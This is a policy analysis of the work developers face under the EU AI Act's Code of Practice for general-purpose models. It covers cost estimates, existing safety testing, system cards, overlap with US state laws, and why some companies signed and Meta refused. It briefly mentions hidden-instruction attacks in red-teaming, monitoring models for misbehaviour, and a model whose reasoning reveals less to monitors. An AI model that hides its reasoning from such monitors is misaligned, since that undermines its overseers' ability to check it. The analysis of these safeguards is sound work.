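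The newcomers would probably have much less money than the companies the drafters had in mind, because the price of reaching 10^25 FLOP has fallen. The Future Society thought that a model of that size required an investment of EUR 234 million. According to Amodei, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If training cost USD 30 million, 10^25 FLOP cost about USD 8 million. Epoch AI inferred the compute from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but the price of 10^25 FLOP would be far below EUR 234 million even if the error were several times larger.

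A developer with EUR 10 million to spend could therefore fall into the upper tier. The compliance work that The Future Society priced at EUR 981,000 would then take about 9% of its combined budget, compared with 0.07% for the company with EUR 2 billion. Lower European pay would reduce that share somewhat, since the group notes that salaries in San Francisco are usually two to three times as high.

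Raising the threshold would remove these developers from the upper tier for a while, but any fixed threshold would have the same problem a few years later. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. That fits the drafters' assumption much better, though a model doesn't become less dangerous because someone else has trained a bigger one. The drafters also suggested thresholds that take capabilities into account. The Code encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which could help a small developer more than a large one, because the small developer has fewer models over which to spread the cost of building its own.

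### Later estimates and industry totals

Researchers, economists and trade associations have published other cost figures since 2023, but these mostly concern different laws or different parts of the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) says that making some AI systems "and models" comply could cost up to EUR 400,000 and add as much as 17% to development costs, but those figures come from the 2021 dispute over high-risk systems. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly USD 600,000 to start and USD 100,000 a year after that for a high-risk system.

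The largest figures come from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. CCIA's *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (March 2025) put the average compliance cost at USD 430 million a year for a large American company, or USD 2.2 billion for the five largest combined. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (July 2025) gave a total of up to USD 97.6 billion a year. Of that, USD 62.5 billion is the upper estimate for possible fines and penalties, and USD 32.9 billion is lost revenue. Direct compliance is the same USD 2.2 billion, about 2% of the total.

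Neither announcement mentions the AI Act. The July one attributes about USD 1 billion of the compliance cost to the DMA and USD 750 million to the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, leaving about USD 450 million for all other EU digital laws combined. Both came out before the duties for model providers began to apply, so they can't include what companies have spent on complying since.

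An older total has the same limitation. *The EU Data Act*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites CSIS research on the DMA, the Digital Services Act and other new technology rules, which put the compliance cost for American service providers at USD 22–50 billion. *Implications of the European Union's Digital Regulations*, a CSIS study by Suominen that CCIA funded, lists the AI Act among measures that the EU had only proposed. The low end of the range is ten times CCIA's later figure for the five largest companies, which suggests that the two estimates cover different companies or different costs.

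The median forecast by Kumar and Manning implies about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. At EUR 1 million each, roughly what The Future Society calculated, compliance would cost their developers about EUR 32 million in total. Even ten times that total would be well below a fifth of the compliance cost that CCIA attributes to other digital laws.

American estimates of rules for frontier developers cover more similar work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies. That is 333 hours per company, or about two person-months, if there are 15 companies, and 1,000 hours if there are only five. Industry groups, including CCIA, said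 5,000 hours was much too low.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as a compliance officer would. Their estimates for the first year were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He presents this as a test of an idea, and the estimates are not very reliable, since the highest is about four times the lowest. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used a similar method for the RAISE Act, New York's legislation on frontier models, and estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about 7 to 18 person-months.

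The chatbots had no access to any company's timesheets, so their agreement with another estimate would prove little. Still, a critic of the New York law and a supporter of binding EU rules both arrived at a workload that a few employees could handle. The federal rule covered only reporting, while The Future Society included evaluations but assumed that every developer already had a team of safety testers, so it did not count their work.

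## How much of the work developers already did

The largest developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results before the EU required it. Work they would have done anyway adds nothing to the incremental burden, so comparing the Code with their earlier practice gives a rough idea of its size. The best evidence is what companies published before August 2025, when the duties began to apply, because anything later may be a response to the Act.

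### Practice before August 2025

Some companies had voluntarily published policies similar to the Safety and Security Framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. To follow the Code, these developers had to revise an existing policy.

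Stelling, Yang and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). They read safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and the frontier developers, and collected passages relevant to each measure in the Code's safety and security section. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

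This result is weaker than it may sound. If there were thirteen companies, five is 38% of them, so a typical measure may have had no published precedent at most of them. "Relevant" is also a loose standard. A company's statement that it sometimes invites outside testers is relevant to the measure on outside testing, even if the testers get three days and an ordinary user account. And a published commitment doesn't prove that anyone did the work. The researchers say their comparison doesn't indicate legal compliance.

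The study also used the third draft of the Code, which had sixteen safety and security commitments where the final chapter has ten, so its findings can't be applied to the final text measure by measure. It does show that most of these measures had some precedent.

Companies' practice can fall far short of their voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had promised the American government in 2023. The average score was 34% for letting outsiders report problems and 23% for protecting model weights, the model's parameters, from theft. On weights, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 67%, Google scored 33%, and Meta and nine others scored zero. Some of those nine, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not frontier developers, and companies seldom describe their security in public, so a zero may partly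 reflect secrecy. Still, security is the area where it is least safe to assume that the Code's requirements were already normal practice.

### Outside testing and hidden abilities

The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, compared the practices of eight companies with particular passages of the Code in its 2025 indicators. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) makes the same comparison for newer models and adds the French company Mistral, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows what the two editions report about outside testing before release, based on company documents and companies' survey answers.

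| Company | Outside testers, 2025 | Longest access, 2025 | Outside testers, 2026 | Longest access, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 named | 2–3 weeks | 5 named | 2–3 weeks |
| Anthropic | 2 named | Not stated | 1 named | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Some, unnamed | 3–5 weeks | 3 named | 2–3 weeks |
| Meta | None mentioned | – | 8 named | Not stated |
| xAI | Some, unnamed | Over 5 weeks | None mentioned | – |
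| Z.ai | 1 named | Not stated | None | – |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | – | None mentioned | – |
| Mistral | Not covered | – | None mentioned | – |

The Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of an appropriate testing period. In 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gave any outside tester more than three weeks of continuous access. This isn't a violation in itself, because the 20 days are only an example. But to follow the example, either company would have to give testers access at least a week earlier or release its models later.

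Testers' independence may be a bigger problem than time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR and the American and British government institutes had no material commercial dependency on it. It did not include Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, the three other groups named as testers of its GPT-5.5 model. If the AI Office reads the Code's rule against financial dependence strictly, OpenAI may need to find other testers for some risks, and there aren't many to choose from.

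Outside testing can also miss the product that people end up using. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not properly test whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that they did. So even when a developer with many testers says it already does external evaluation, that evaluation can fall short of what the Code asks for.

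Developers had already done more of the work on elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described suitable methods, such as giving the model tools, letting it make several attempts or testing a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The other five companies mentioned none. By 2026, Meta had described a similar range of methods, and xAI had reported testing versions without safeguards. This part of the Code probably required little new work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

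Meta shows why the 2026 edition can't serve as a baseline. The company went from no outside testers to eight in a year. The cause may have been the Act, California's new law, or the change in Meta's leadership. The institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published new or fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If the Act was the cause, the work belongs in the incremental burden, but a 2026 baseline would count it as existing practice.

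### What a system card already contains

Developers usually release a flagship model with a system card, a public document about its tests and safeguards. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says Model Reports "are basically system cards" that companies give the AI Office. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the card for those two Anthropic models is more than 200 pages long.

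OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the model, allows a closer comparison.

| Part of the Model Report | What OpenAI published | What the AI Office should get as well |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | Two short paragraphs on data and training, with more on alignment | The architecture and a fuller account of training |
| Test results | Scores on many tests, usually beside the previous model's, with notes on their limits | How testers ran and scored every relevant evaluation, and with what resources |
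| Samples | Examples chosen to illustrate a point, some of them abridged | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, unredacted |
| Safeguards | General descriptions of encryption, access controls and monitoring | Each measure, and how it meets the requirements |
| Outside testing | Summaries of results | Any available reports by the testers themselves |
| Reasons for release | An overview of seven safety findings | A detailed argument, and the conditions under which it would fail |

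OpenAI must already have most of the information in the third column. Its staff know the architecture, and its test logs contain the samples. It would only have to write the information up, check it and get its lawyers to agree. The detailed argument for release is harder, though OpenAI comes close to one in places. For instance, it reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less to monitors than the previous model's did, and says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that the model behaves well. It would have to tell a regulator where that limit is. The Model Report must also cover the company's development plans for the next six months, which few companies would willingly publish.

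OpenAI also revises its cards quickly. The change log for Astra has six entries from the first four weeks, including corrected health scores and information on two smaller models. So keeping a Model Report current will be familiar work for the company, although a new version for a regulator needs more formality than a public correction.

The card gives the scale of some tests but little information for estimating staff time. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* also names the British institute and Apollo Research, bringing the number of outside testers to at least three. The closest staffing figure is for Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine biology experts and two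 chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from it. The number of days they worked isn't public, but two weeks each would come to about five person-months.

OpenAI would probably have done much of this work without the Act. It says that its own safety framework required safeguards on Astra even inside the company, and that it tightened controls after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It also extended monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". The system card doesn't mention EU law. That isn't proof, because companies don't usually credit regulators in such documents, but a developer whose model can find and exploit unknown security flaws has its own reasons to be careful.

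### Where the Code most plausibly adds work

Harmful manipulation is the clearest case. All signatories to the Safety and Security chapter must assess it, yet the Future of Life Institute found nothing on it in the card for GPT-5.5. For Meta's Muse Spark, it found only some tests of social engineering, which Meta treated as a cyber risk. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on two scenarios, one about discouraging people from voting and one about political polarisation. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants, which required an ethics review. Such studies are slow, and the field has no standard method for assessing manipulation. Even METR's example framework leaves the risk tier for manipulation for the company to fill in.

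The Code calls for written acceptance criteria that are measurable. Every large developer has some kind of threshold, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that many are qualitative. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had passed one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. METR offers a measurable tier for cyber offence, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A developer can write such a criterion in minutes, but it takes more work to find out how long experts need, run the challenges, and agree internally to be bound by the result.

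Six-monthly updates may be less of a burden than they seem for a company that releases models quickly. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and released Astra ten weeks later. At that pace, an older flagship may no longer be among the company's most capable models when its first update is due. The company still has to write a Model Report for each new flagship, but it was already writing a system card for each one. A developer with one major release a year benefits less from this.

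Even a leading developer might have to create new management roles. The institute recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, and says it is unclear which body there could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. At OpenAI, leadership can override the internal safety group. The Code lets executives make the final decision but requires someone separate to monitor it.

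A rough calculation shows how much the starting point matters. It compares a leading laboratory, which already tests for every risk except manipulation and may or may not have a full-time risk officer, with a company that starts from nothing. The work includes 12 person-months of testing for the four compulsory risks, as in the earlier example; one and a half employees supporting outside evaluators for three months, as The Future Society assumes; and one full-time risk officer for a year.

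| First-year work, in person-months | Total | New for a leading laboratory | New for a company starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing four risks on one model | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Supporting outside evaluators | 4.5 | About 1 | 4.5 |
| Risk officer | 12 | 0–12 | 12 |
| Total | 28.5 | About 4–16 | 28.5 |

These figures are illustrative and leave out the Framework, the Model Report, legal review, incident monitoring and security. Two six-monthly updates, each with half the original testing, would add up to 12 person-months for either company. But the difference between the columns is probably real, because a leading laboratory mostly extends existing teams, while the other company has to hire one.

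xAI and Mistral seem closer to the right-hand column. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. By the institute's page references, all the results for xAI's Grok 4.1 on weapons, hacking and deception fit on pages 2 to 4 of its card, while Anthropic used 11 pages for chemical and biological risks alone. xAI also assigned Grok 4.1 no risk tier. The institute found no published framework at Mistral and no mention of dangerous-capability tests for its Large 3 model.

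The institute can only see what companies disclose, and the Code lets a company keep its Framework confidential in many cases, so Mistral could have a good one that it hasn't published. A company with a limited programme may also have weaker models, which need less testing. Even so, the same duty generally takes more staff time for a company that had done less of the work already.

### One document for several laws

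The Act isn't the only law that requires this work. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for employees of AI companies, compares the Code with SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. The table adds one detail from the Future of Life Institute about outside testing.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, with stricter duties above USD 500 million in revenue | Signatories with systemic-risk models, normally above 10^25 FLOP |
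| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by AI on its own, escape from human control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Framework | Published by large developers, who may redact sensitive parts and must follow it | Given to the AI Office, with a public summary if necessary |
| Outside testing | Large developers must say how far they used it | Normally required |
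| Security of weights | Large developers describe their practices and must follow them | Companies set a goal that covers certain attackers, and must meet it |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A company could satisfy both laws by publishing one framework that covers the three risks they share, plus manipulation for the EU and autonomous crime for California. It could also use the framework in New York, where a similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires more detail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core in most of the frontier rules it compares: a published safety plan, a search for dangerous capabilities and measures to prevent catastrophe.

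Developers can also reuse work across incident reports. If a model contributes to someone's death in a way that all three laws cover, its developer must report to New York within 72 hours, the AI Office within 10 days and California within 15 days, provided that nobody else is in immediate danger. A team that has gathered the facts for New York can reuse them in the other two reports, though it still has to fill in three forms and deal with three authorities.

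The EU and California rules overlap only partly. The law firm Freshfields describes the EU's approach as more prescriptive, with documents that companies must submit to the regulator. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Using one framework for both reduces the work of analyzing risks more than the work of reporting to regulators.

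Overlapping laws also make the incremental burden harder to define. If the Act and SB 53 both require the same six person-months of work, repealing either one saves nothing, because the other still applies, but repealing both saves all six. For developers large enough to fall under SB 53's stricter duties, this overlap lowers the Act's incremental burden, regardless of what they were doing voluntarily before. It doesn't lower the burden for developers whose models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because SB 53 doesn't cover them.

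### Codified practice or a new duty

This overlap may mean that the rules add little burden, because they codify what responsible developers already do. The European Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as "concrete state-of-the-art practices". Similarly, METR's example framework defines its tier for chemical and biological weapons partly by reference to three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose developers had already applied extra safeguards as a precaution.

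On the other reading, the practice was a light burden because it was optional. A developer could run a test for one model, skip it for the next and rewrite its policy when a competitor caught up. interface's *From Code to Compliance* calls the Code the first major effort to turn high-level safety principles into "enforceable measures", and a company that values its flexibility would object to that enforceability. It loses the option to stop, and its lawyers will want to review everything its safety team used to publish on its own.

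Developers have used that option. Anthropic ran controlled trials to measure how much Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with dangerous biology, but ran none for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of OpenAI running a similar randomised trial after GPT-5. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to danger, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do.

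The incremental burden can grow even if the law stays the same. Suppose a developer spends 12 person-months testing each model and would do so without the Act. The Act then adds nothing. Two years later, fiercer competition would lead the developer to cut testing to 8 person-months if the Act didn't exist. The Act now adds 4 person-months, even though the developer does no more testing than before. The Act's benefit to the public also comes from those 4 person-months, since that testing would otherwise have stopped.

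However, the Code is more flexible than the second reading suggests. It lists controlled trials as one possible method, so a signatory may drop them if its other tests are good enough. A signatory has the least flexibility when deciding whether to release a model, because it is bound by criteria it wrote in advance and the AI Office wants exceptions based on competitors' behaviour to be rare.

For a leading laboratory in 2026, the first reading is therefore more accurate about staff time, while the second is more accurate about legal risk and freedom to change course. The first reading hardly applies to a company with a limited safety programme, because most of the practices the Code wrote down were its competitors'.

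## Which developers signed the Code of Practice, and why Meta did not

Developers know their own costs better than outsiders do, so their decisions to sign or refuse the Code are indirect evidence of how much work they expected. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, and the AI Office asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August. The first signatories therefore had about three weeks to read the final text and estimate the work, before anyone had experience following it.

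Signing is also a fairly light commitment. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal that a provider intends to follow the Code. A senior executive or someone else who can bind the company emails a completed form to the AI Office. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version, so they have not agreed in advance to future changes.

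### Who is on the list

The European Commission's list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission listed 28 by April 2026 and 21 at the start of August 2026. In September it still listed the same 21, again with xAI separate.

| Status in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Listed since August 2025 | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer |
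| Joined later | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, AI Studio Delta |
| No longer listed | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA (apparently renamed re-inventa), Virtuo Turing |
| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |

All eight missing names disappeared between mid-April and 1 August 2026, and the Commission gives no reason on its page. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the eight may have done so because the Commission was about to gain the power to impose fines. Or the AI Office may have removed companies that don't provide models, since it had also let "potential future" providers sign. Because all eight disappeared in the same period, removal by the AI Office seems somewhat more likely than eight separate decisions to withdraw, but the approach of enforcement could also have led them all to leave then. None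 of the eight is a frontier developer, so their departure is little evidence of the burden on the largest companies.

The 21 remaining signatories also differ in how much they committed to by signing. A company without a systemic-risk model can sign the Safety and Security chapter voluntarily, but it must then name the models it will apply the chapter to. For most of the smaller companies, signing probably means little more than keeping the documentation and following the copyright measures. The expensive duties mainly concern the few signatories at or near the frontier, chiefly Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral further behind.

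### Why the large developers signed

According to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025), Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the Code, and OpenAI followed on 11 July, one day after the Code's publication. Mistral doesn't seem to have published its reasons in any detail.

OpenAI signed the Code. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company made its signature conditional on formal approval of the text and said that the Code "reinforces" safety measures it had pioneered. It listed the Preparedness Framework it first published in 2023 and updated in April 2025, the system cards for major releases, a public page of safety test results, a network of outside testers, and a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI was arguing that the Code codifies existing practice, and it has an obvious interest in making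 that argument.

Most of the announcement, though, is about OpenAI's expansion in Europe. The company described EU countries as among its top markets and launched a European sales and investment drive, including bids to help build publicly supported data centres and new partnerships with governments. A company seeking that kind of business has a reason to be on good terms with Brussels, however burdensome the Code is. OpenAI asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups, but made no such request for itself.

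Anthropic also said that the Code's Safety and Security Frameworks build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Its main concern was flexibility. Anthropic had revised that policy several times in under two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards was meant to stop. It also pointed out that the industry was still working out how to assess the risks that the Code names. If the AI Office held companies to the methods of 2025, Anthropic's staff would have to keep following procedures they no longer thought useful. The Code allows revisions, but the AI Office can see each one.

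Microsoft was more cautious at first. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters eight days after the code's publication that the company would probably sign but still needed "to read the documents" (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). The only benefit he mentioned was direct contact between the AI Office and industry. Two weeks later, Microsoft was on the list of signatories.

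Google signed with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final text was better than earlier drafts, but warned that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets could "chill" the development and use of models in Europe.

Google's concern about slower approvals is hard to match to the Code, which lets a signatory release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its Model Report. Google may have meant its own internal approvals, which the Code can slow down, or it may have worried about how the AI Office would act in practice. The concern about trade secrets has a clearer basis, because the AI Office sees development plans and other details that the public version of a Model Report can omit, and these could leak.

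xAI accepted one chapter of three. In a statement reported by The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company said that the Act and the Code had a part that promotes AI safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

Staff time does not easily explain that choice. xAI signed the chapter that requires by far the most work and refused the two lighter ones, even though its thin safety programme left it with more to build than most large developers. This suggests that it was weighing legal exposure, mainly over copyright, or making a point of principle. It presumably preferred to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way rather than promise to follow the Code's measures.

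### What Meta objected to

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's refusal in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025. He began by saying that Europe is "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the Code creates "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that this over-reach would slow the creation and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them. On this last point, he said Meta shared the concerns of 45 European companies that had asked for a delay to the rules.

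In his published objections, Kaplan did not name a specific measure or give a cost in money, staff or time. The objections can still be tested against the Code by looking for the provisions that best fit them.

### Legal uncertainty

The Code contains plenty of vague language. Signatories must use "state of the art" methods, find "appropriate" testing periods and decide when one model is "similarly safe or safer" than another. More than a year after the Code was published, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to interpret just one of the ten safety and security commitments, the eighth, which covers who in a company is responsible for risk. The study considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law, the purpose of the rules and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It concentrates on the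 first of the commitment's three measures because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. A company that signed in August 2025 had to set up these roles without that help.

Copyright is also uncertain. The law firm Crowell's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* calls the relationship between the Act and copyright law complex, partly because copyright is still essentially a matter of national law and partly because the Act has effects outside the EU. A developer that trains in California may therefore have to work out which country's rules its copyright policy must satisfy, and signing the Code doesn't settle this.

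The Code is as uncertain as Kaplan claimed, but it is much more specific than the Act. Without the Code, Meta has to work out for itself what Article 55 means by state-of-the-art evaluation, with no example of a suitable testing period and no list of risks to start from.

Not signing is still a coherent position, at least for a company with Meta's legal budget. The Commission checks whether signatories follow the Code, so an unclear phrase in the Code can put a signatory in the wrong even when its conduct would have satisfied the Act. A company that trusts its lawyers' reading of two short articles of the Act may prefer to defend that reading rather than show that it has kept dozens of detailed promises.

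### Measures beyond the Act

The Code's drafters denied that they had added anything to providers' existing duties. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes a description of the Code as guidance that helps providers meet those duties without "imposing additional burdens". This claim is hard to defend in full.

The external testing requirement is the best support for Meta's claim that the Code goes beyond the Act. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, but doesn't specify who must do it. The Act's preamble lists internal testing and independent external testing as alternatives. The Code normally requires external testing, which adds work for any developer that would have done all its testing in-house. Meta had reported no outside testing in 2025, while OpenAI, its main competitor, had named nine outside testers, so the requirement would have changed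 more at Meta.

The eighth commitment is further from the wording of the law. According to the European Commission, it requires providers to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". Article 55 doesn't mention company culture.

The defence of the Code is that the Act left details to be filled in later. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act sets high-level duties which companies may meet by different technical means, and that the Code offers guidance on how to do so. It also notes that Article 56 requires a code to cover "at least" the obligations for providers, which sets no upper limit on its contents. Article 55 already requires outside testing if such testing is part of the state of the art, but if it is only one acceptable method among several, the Code has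 added a duty. Developers' practices in 2025 varied too much to settle the question.

Companies can decline to sign the Code, but this answers Kaplan's second objection, that the Code exceeds the law, only if the AI Office really accepts other ways of complying. The Office suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's. If it treated every difference as a defect, external evaluation would become compulsory for everyone, even though it isn't in Article 55. How much the objection matters therefore depends on enforcement, which had not begun when Kaplan wrote.

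The Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular with opt-outs, and obeying robots.txt is a direct way to do that. The Code's other copyright measures, a complaints procedure for rightsholders and technical safeguards against infringing output, are harder to find in the Act's wording. Google and xAI made the same objection to the copyright chapter as Meta, which makes it the most widely shared complaint among the large developers, though Google still signed the chapter.

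Refusing to sign the Code gains Meta very little relief from the duties on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the heaviest of these duties come from the Act. They might seem Meta's most natural grievance, since its main models at the time, the Llama series, were open-weight. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, see what they do with it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. It therefore has to show that the risks are acceptable even with no working safeguards, which a company offering only a chatbot can avoid. But the Act itself denies the open-source exemption to systemic-risk models, and the Commission's guidelines, not the Code, deny it to models whose licences limit users. The Code even makes some concessions to open releases, such as replacing the ban on infringing uses with a warning.

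Most of the Code sets numbers and procedures for duties that already exist, so "far beyond" is an exaggeration for that part. The phrase fairly describes a few measures, including external evaluation, the most costly of them.

### Harm to European businesses

Kaplan's third objection is that companies in Europe will build their products on older models if compliance delays new ones or keeps them out of the market. Compliance could cause such delays. In the release calendar for the imaginary Heron model, a badly organised developer could lose four months, though a well-organised one would lose two weeks.

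The objection is weaker as a reason not to sign, because the duties that could delay a model apply with or without a signature. European developers were also split on signing, whatever they thought of the rules, and Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were among the first 26 signatories. The Code's documentation is partly meant for the businesses Kaplan had in mind. He offered no estimate of the harm, and neither did Google, which signed despite a similar fear.

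### Outside the Code

Meta still has to obey the Act and explain its own methods of compliance to the AI Office, and it can expect closer scrutiny than signatories get. According to the European Commission, the AI Office may make extra requests for information and model access at any point in a model's life, and will typically want more detail, including about modifications. A developer that updates its models every few weeks could have a lot of correspondence to handle.

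Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face smaller fines and less scrutiny. He also reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, because Meta refused and stayed in the market, but the Commission did attach a disadvantage to refusing and announced it before the companies decided.

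How Meta argues to the AI Office that it complies isn't public, so the available evidence is indirect. By mid-2026 the company had published a fuller safety framework and named eight outside testers for a new model, so it was doing much of what the Code asks on safety, the area where the Code adds most. In January 2026, researchers looked for Meta's public training summary and found none, but they also found none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which had signed, so signing had made no visible difference on the duty that outsiders can check most easily.

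The main Chinese developers have not signed the Code either. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and none of them was on the Commission's list in September 2026. Their absence is harder to interpret than Meta's refusal, because Meta gave reasons. They may object to the Code, see too little business in Europe to justify signing, or doubt that the AI Office could do much about a model that people download for free. The Future of Life Institute found no outside testing before release at Alibaba or DeepSeek, so following the Code would probably require more new work from them than from OpenAI.

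### Meta's other signatures in 2026

In July 2026, Meta signed a separate European code, which covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content under Article 50 of the Act. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, took this as a sign that a company once opposed to European rules on ideological grounds had come to accept them. PPC Land (2026) more convincingly calls the reversal "narrower than it looks", since a company can accept rules on labels and reject a code on models without contradicting itself. In its announcement, Meta warned that too many labels would add "regulatory complexity for providers", and in September it was still not on the list of signatories to the general-purpose code.

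Declining to sign also has different consequences under the two codes. PPC Land explains that a company that doesn't sign the labelling code may have to convince authorities in several member states, each judging its methods separately. A company that doesn't sign the model code has to convince only the AI Office, though at greater length than a signatory would. This may explain why Meta signed the labelling code but not the model code, though the company hasn't said so.

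Meta was also reluctant to accept outside review in the United States. In June 2026, the American government was pressing it to submit its AI for federal review, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, described it as the last holdout among the major American developers. The burden of EU compliance doesn't explain that reluctance, so Meta's refusal to sign the Code may partly reflect a general dislike of outside inspection. If so, the refusal would be weaker evidence that the Code is unusually burdensome.

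By the end of September, Meta had softened its position somewhat. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists it among six companies that signed a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Meta apparently accepts outside checks in principle, at least when no regulator can fine it for falling short.

### The Signatory Taskforce

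Companies that sign can also join the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they and the Office discuss how to apply the Code. Most signatories had joined by the time it was set up, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members.

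Members discuss what the commitments mean in practice, new research, and changes in the technology, and they comment on draft guidance. These discussions can't replace public consultation, and the AI Office publishes the group's rules of procedure and list of members. The group has to meet only once a year, but it held its first meeting on 30 January 2026 and its fourth on 17 July. CADE reported that the July meeting dealt with safety and copyright.

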